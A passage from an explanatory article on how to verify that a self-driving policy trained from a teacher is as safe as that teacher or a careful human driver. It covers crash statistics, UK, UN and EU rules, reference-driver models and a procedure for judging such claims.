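| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 100% | 26 | 120 million |

Showing that a policy is far safer than human drivers takes far fewer miles than showing that it matches a safe teacher. By the rule of three, about 14 million miles without a serious crash would show a rate below 0.21 per million miles. But if the teacher had about 0.01 serious crashes per million miles, as Waymo's cars do, the 20% comparison would take more than 30 billion miles for each driver.

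No developer can drive far enough before a release to compare the crash rates of a student and its teacher. Near-collisions and hard braking happen often enough to compare sooner, but they are useful only if they predict crashes for the policy being tested. A student that drives differently from its teacher may have a different ratio of near misses to crashes.

### The careful and competent driver

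British law sets a safety standard that doesn't depend on the teacher. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that the law already holds human drivers to this standard. It is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes impaired and distracted people.

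The principles are not yet final. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published on 17 June, proposes ten, including obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and behaving predictably. The consultation ran until 9 September, and the final principles should go to Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026).

The tenth principle matters most for a policy that learned from people. It would require data from human drivers, and comparisons with them, to represent similar places and unimpaired, attentive, law-abiding British drivers. A developer couldn't rely on a human teacher who rolls through stop signs, or on recordings from Las Vegas without evidence that they apply to Leeds.

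Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard was too low for machines that never tire. Industry respondents replied that nobody had defined a higher one or could measure it. The Department for Transport also rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, because British trials will be too small to test it for some years and crash figures are available only after a vehicle is on the road.

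The government would judge vehicles by their behaviour, and it expects those that behave like careful and competent drivers to be as safe as those drivers. That is plausible, but judging behaviour has the same weakness as measuring agreement with a teacher. A vehicle may look careful to an examiner and still fail in rare situations, and one that drives safely in an unfamiliar way may look wrong.

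A policy can also be safer on average but more dangerous for one group. The safety charity RoSPA warns that overall comparisons with human drivers can mask important differences. For instance, a faster student might prevent ten collisions between cars but cause five with cyclists. The sixth draft principle rules out any disproportionate increase in risk to a group of road users.

### The UN rules

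In June 2026, a United Nations vehicle forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that automated systems must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must also have an audited system for managing safety, show that their test methods are credible and monitor their vehicles after release. Monitoring can reveal failures that nobody thought to test, which no comparison with a teacher can do.

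The rules are not yet in force as a binding UN regulation. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives the countries in the relevant agreement six months to object. If no more than a fifth of them object, the regulation, No. 185, then takes effect. The United States belongs to a separate agreement. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in that agreement decides through its own procedures how much of the global text to adopt.

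The main difficulty is that a "competent and careful" driver is defined only in general terms. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposed explanation that would have manufacturers state how they apply the term, without presuming any one approach to be better. This leaves room for new methods, but two manufacturers could define the driver differently and both claim to meet the same standard. The UN forum may adopt the full guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

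### Models of an attentive driver

A reference-driver model is a program that simulates a careful driver, and testers can run it on the same scenes as the student. UN Regulation No. 157, which is in force for automated lane keeping, includes two such models as guidance for deciding which crashes a good driver could prevent.

The first model detects a car in the next lane when the car strays more than 0.375 m from the centre of that lane. After another 1.15 seconds, it brakes hard if a collision is less than two seconds away. The second model predicts the paths of both cars and brakes gently or firmly depending on the threat.

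Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 real near-crashes in which another car cut in. They replaced each human driver's braking with the models' responses. With no response, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

The first model braked later than the human in 27 of the 34 events where it reacted, and it crashed in three. The second had no crashes but typically braked 0.7 seconds before the human, and once it braked for a car two lanes away. If a regulator used the first model as the benchmark, a policy could pass despite crashes that ordinary people avoid. With the second as the benchmark, a crash could look preventable even though no person would have braked in time.

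The sample is small and excludes drivers who steered away, so it doesn't show how the models would do in other situations. Olleja and colleagues believe the drivers in it were probably no more careful than average, which makes the first model's result worse. Reference drivers are still worth developing because, unlike a simulator teacher, they can work without privileged information. But they need to be tested against real near-crashes before anyone uses them to approve a policy.

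### Safe distances and limits on deaths

Formal rules judge the student's margin for error without asking what any driver would have done. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, an industry proposal, calculates the smallest distance from which a following car can always stop in time:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is its maximum acceleration before it responds. The rear car will brake at b_min or harder, and the front car will brake at no more than b_max. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

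The guarantee holds only if these assumptions are true. For two cars at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the required distance is 40 m if b_min is 4 m/s² and 22 m if b_min is 6 m/s². A developer can therefore gain a lot of efficiency by assuming the following car will brake harder. The rule also specifies only when a driver must respond, and a careful driver would often slow down earlier.

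Some distance rules are already law. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of fully automated vehicles for certain uses, such as services within a fixed area. The European Commission amended it in March 2026, but the figures here are from the original text.

Under the regulation, an automated car turning across oncoming traffic should not make the oncoming driver slow down. In dense traffic, the driver may have to brake, but at no more than 3 m/s² after a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. At 50 km/h, this means the oncoming car must be at least 3.8 seconds away. Suppose a teacher turns only when the oncoming car is six seconds away, while one student accepts 4.5 seconds and another accepts three. If the students are scored by agreement with the teacher, both are wrong, but only the one that accepts three seconds breaks the legal limit.

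The regulation also requires a car to cut its speed by at least 20 km/h before any impact with a pedestrian who steps out from behind an obstruction. This applies whatever the teacher knew, so it tests for the weakness that privileged teachers tend to pass on. But a car can meet such a requirement and still drive poorly in situations the rules don't cover.

An absolute limit on deaths covers every situation. The European Commission suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one in ten million hours, although manufacturers may justify another measure. Confirming that a system meets this limit would take 30 million hours without a death, by the rule of three. Waymo's 271 million miles took about 14 million hours, assuming an average speed of 20 mph.

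The Commission based the suggested limit on existing crash data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. While the regulation was still a draft, ETSC, a European road-safety organisation, objected that old national averages could let safety deteriorate in some services. It wanted limits below recent crash rates for the same kind of service or area. Meeting these stricter limits would be even harder to verify before release.

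### A procedure for judging a claim

Anyone who claims that a student is faster than its teacher and equally safe can check the claim in six steps:

1. Before testing, choose the measure of efficiency, the safety measures and δ. Set an absolute limit on crashes too, so that a bad teacher can't make a bad student acceptable.
2. Run the student and its actual teacher through the same unfamiliar scenes, in traffic that reacts. Give the student only the sensors it will have on the road. Include hidden hazards and states that the student's own mistakes produce.
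3. Test efficiency and each safety measure separately. The student passes only if it is faster and the upper limit on its extra crashes is below δ. Report the results for pedestrians and cyclists on their own.
4. Examine the scenes where the student gained time. Find out which delay it removed, how much room it left and whether anyone with priority had to brake.
5. Check those scenes against traffic law, a legal time gap and, if a well-tested one exists, a model of an attentive driver.
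6. State the highest crash rate that the test can't rule out. If that rate would be unacceptable on a road, release the policy only in stages, with a crash limit that automatically ends the trial.
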